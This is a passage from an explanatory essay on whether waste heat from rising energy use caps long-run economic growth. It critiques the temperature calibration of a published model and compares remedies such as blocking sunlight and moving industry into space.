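| 1% | 1% | 6.9 K | 19% |
| 2% | 1.9% | No warming | None |

The last three cases have no ceiling. Even in the first, the economy stagnates instead of collapsing. On Hein and Rudelle's curve, by contrast, efficiency improves only while energy use grows, so a cap on heat also caps GDP.

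The baseline of 0.4% may be too pessimistic. Curtis and Lugauer subtract 1.5% growth in energy use from 1.9% growth in output per person. If the energy figure is for the whole world, they should compare it with total output, which grew faster. In Abbot and Malani's data, a like-for-like comparison gives 1.2% a year, which would also be the model's long-run growth rate.

The 5% share matters because it makes part of the damage permanent. If all the damage fell on the level of output, growth would slow under the same equations but never stop. Curtis and Lugauer take their 5% from earlier modeling rather than from measurements.

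They also hold saving constant and assume technology improves at a preset rate. As they acknowledge, people in a stagnating economy on an overheated planet would have a strong reason to invest in producing less heat, which could restart growth. They leave out climate tipping points, which could make the outcome worse.

### A problem with the temperatures

The dates in Curtis and Lugauer's simulations are much too early. Their April 2025 draft gives the temperature as

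T = [(absorbed sunlight + waste heat) ÷ σ]^(1/4)

with both kinds of heat in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. This is Murphy's equation without the 33 K that he adds for the greenhouse effect. Sunlight alone gives 255 K, but Curtis and Lugauer choose the size of the waste-heat term so that the equation gives 288 K in 2022. In effect, they attribute the whole natural greenhouse effect to human waste heat. That would take about 150 watts per square meter, nearly 4,000 times the actual figure.

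If waste heat started at 150 watts per square meter and grew 1.5% a year, the planet would warm by 0.4 K in the first year. Curtis and Lugauer report only 1 to 2 K by 2100, so their simulations can't have followed the equation and calibration as printed. Even 1 to 2 K is far too high, because today's waste heat of 0.04 watts per square meter, growing at the same rate, would add about 0.03 K by 2100, or 0.07 K with climate feedbacks.

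The draft also overstates how important waste heat is today. It puts waste heat at about 0.1 watts per square meter and the effect of greenhouse gases at 5 to 10 times that. Abbot and Malani point out that the 0.1 in Murphy's equation is four times the heat released per square meter of the Earth's surface, because the equation later divides that figure by four. According to Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat*, greenhouse gases add 60 to 100 times as much heat as energy use does.

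Waste heat would have to start at 40 to 75 times its actual level to produce 1 to 2 K of warming by 2100 without feedbacks. At 1.5% growth a year, actual waste heat would take 250 to 290 years to reach that level. The simulated economy settles into its long-run state around 2600, so a corrected version would settle closer to 2850 or 2900.

The link between long-run growth and heat per unit of output doesn't depend on the starting level, so the correction doesn't change it. *Economics Letters* published the work in August 2025 as *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, and the abstract of that version still concludes that lasting growth depends on dealing with the heat.

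### Blocking sunlight

If the planet absorbed less sunlight, people could release more heat at the same temperature. Hein and Rudelle consider two ways to reduce absorption. Aircraft could spread reflective particles, such as sulfates, in the upper atmosphere. This method needs no technological breakthrough, but it is controversial because its side effects are hard to predict and people would have to keep replacing the particles. Mirrors in space would be much harder to build but easier to control.

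If these methods block a share m of sunlight, Hein and Rudelle's formula becomes

GDP ceiling = 0.928 × [ (1 − m) × R/E₀ + (H/C) × (S/E₀) + m × (S/E₀) ]^1.48

where the other symbols are the same as in the original formula. The first term shrinks slightly because solar panels and crops get less light. The last term is the extra waste heat that people can release. Blocking 2% of sunlight in scenario 3 roughly triples the ceiling, from 1,784 to about 5,500.

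However, the Earth already reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and blocking that part doesn't cool the planet. Waste heat can replace only the 70% of the blocked light that the Earth would have absorbed, so the last term should be 0.7 × m × (S/E₀). The ceiling then rises 2.4-fold, to about 4,200. At 2% growth, this postpones the limit by 44 years instead of 57.

Sunshades look more useful if the calculation includes climate feedbacks. Feedbacks lower scenario 3's ceiling to about 530 because the planet can tolerate less waste heat, but each watt of sunlight that a shade blocks still allows one more watt of waste heat. Blocking 2% of sunlight then raises the ceiling 4.6-fold, to about 2,400, and postpones reaching it by 77 years.

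Sunshades of this kind exist only as designs. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that the mirrors would weigh about 10 million tonnes. Launching them from Earth on rockets that carry 100 tonnes each would take 100,000 launches, or about 27 a day for ten years.

Relying on the mirrors would also be dangerous. If they failed while people kept releasing the extra heat, the planet would warm by a further 1.6 K without feedbacks or 3.6 K with them. An economy already at its temperature limit would have to cut its energy use drastically and quickly.

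Blocking more sunlight has diminishing benefits. Abbot and Malani note that even total darkness would hardly delay their boiling limit, because exponential growth in energy use would soon replace the missing heat. At 2.3% growth in energy use, the delay would be about 20 years. With scenario 4's limit of 7 K and 2% GDP growth, the delay would be about 210 years, but all crops would have to grow under lamps.

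### Moving industry into space

A factory in orbit releases its heat directly to space, so it doesn't warm the Earth. The energy has to be used in orbit too, because power beamed down to the surface becomes waste heat there.

Hein and Rudelle distinguish two versions of a space economy. In one, people stay on Earth and buy things produced in space, as they already do with satellite communications. In the other, people live and work in space, and neither their energy use nor their output would count toward the Earth's. The first is more useful for raising a ceiling on the GDP of people on Earth, but it doesn't suit every product. Computing could move to space because satellites can send the results down as data, which carries almost no energy, but heating, cooling and local transport have to happen where people are.

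How much moving energy use to space helps depends on the share that stays on Earth. If 90% moved, total energy use could be ten times as high for the same heat on Earth. On the energy-GDP curve, that would raise a heat-limited GDP ceiling 30-fold. The table compares this with other measures, and its last two columns show how long each would postpone the limit.

| Measure | Rise in the ceiling | At 2% growth | At one GDP doubling a year |
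|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 1 K of greenhouse warming (scenario 3) | 1.8-fold | 30 years | 10 months |
| Doubling GDP per unit of energy | 2-fold | 35 years | 1 year |
| Blocking 2% of sunlight (scenario 3, without feedbacks) | 2.4-fold | 44 years | 15 months |
| Moving half of energy use to space | 2.8-fold | 52 years | 18 months |
| Moving 90% of energy use to space | 30-fold | 172 years | 5 years |

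If the economy doubles every year, none of these measures postpones the ceiling for long unless people keep extending the measure. Only the use of space could be extended very far.

Apart from satellite services, industry in space consists mostly of demonstrations as of 2026. In 2024, the American company Varda Space Industries brought back drug crystals it had grown in orbit. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that AI data centers use. If 15,000 satellites each used 10 kilowatts, their combined power would be 0.15 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's energy use.

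The space economy would have to grow enormously before the Earth reached its limit. Hein and Rudelle calculate that if total GDP kept growing 1% a year after that point, the space economy would overtake the Earth's within 70 years. They worry that a world with a low ceiling could not afford to start a space economy. One plan they cite would cost the equivalent of 30% of world GDP in 2000. They argue that the economy would need to be at least ten times larger to pay for it, because societies rarely spend more than a few percent of GDP on research and development.

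This worry seems exaggerated if the 30% is a total cost. Spread over 30 years, it would be 1% of the year-2000 economy each year, or about 0.5% of today's. A low ceiling would still make the investment harder, because many other uses compete for money in a stagnant economy. The larger obstacle may be that nobody yet knows how to run mines and factories in space at a competitive cost.

If people solved that problem, the next limit on energy would be the Sun's total output, which is about 20 trillion times the world's energy use in 2017. If GDP grew 2% a year on Hein and Rudelle's curve, energy use would reach that level in about 2,300 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years.
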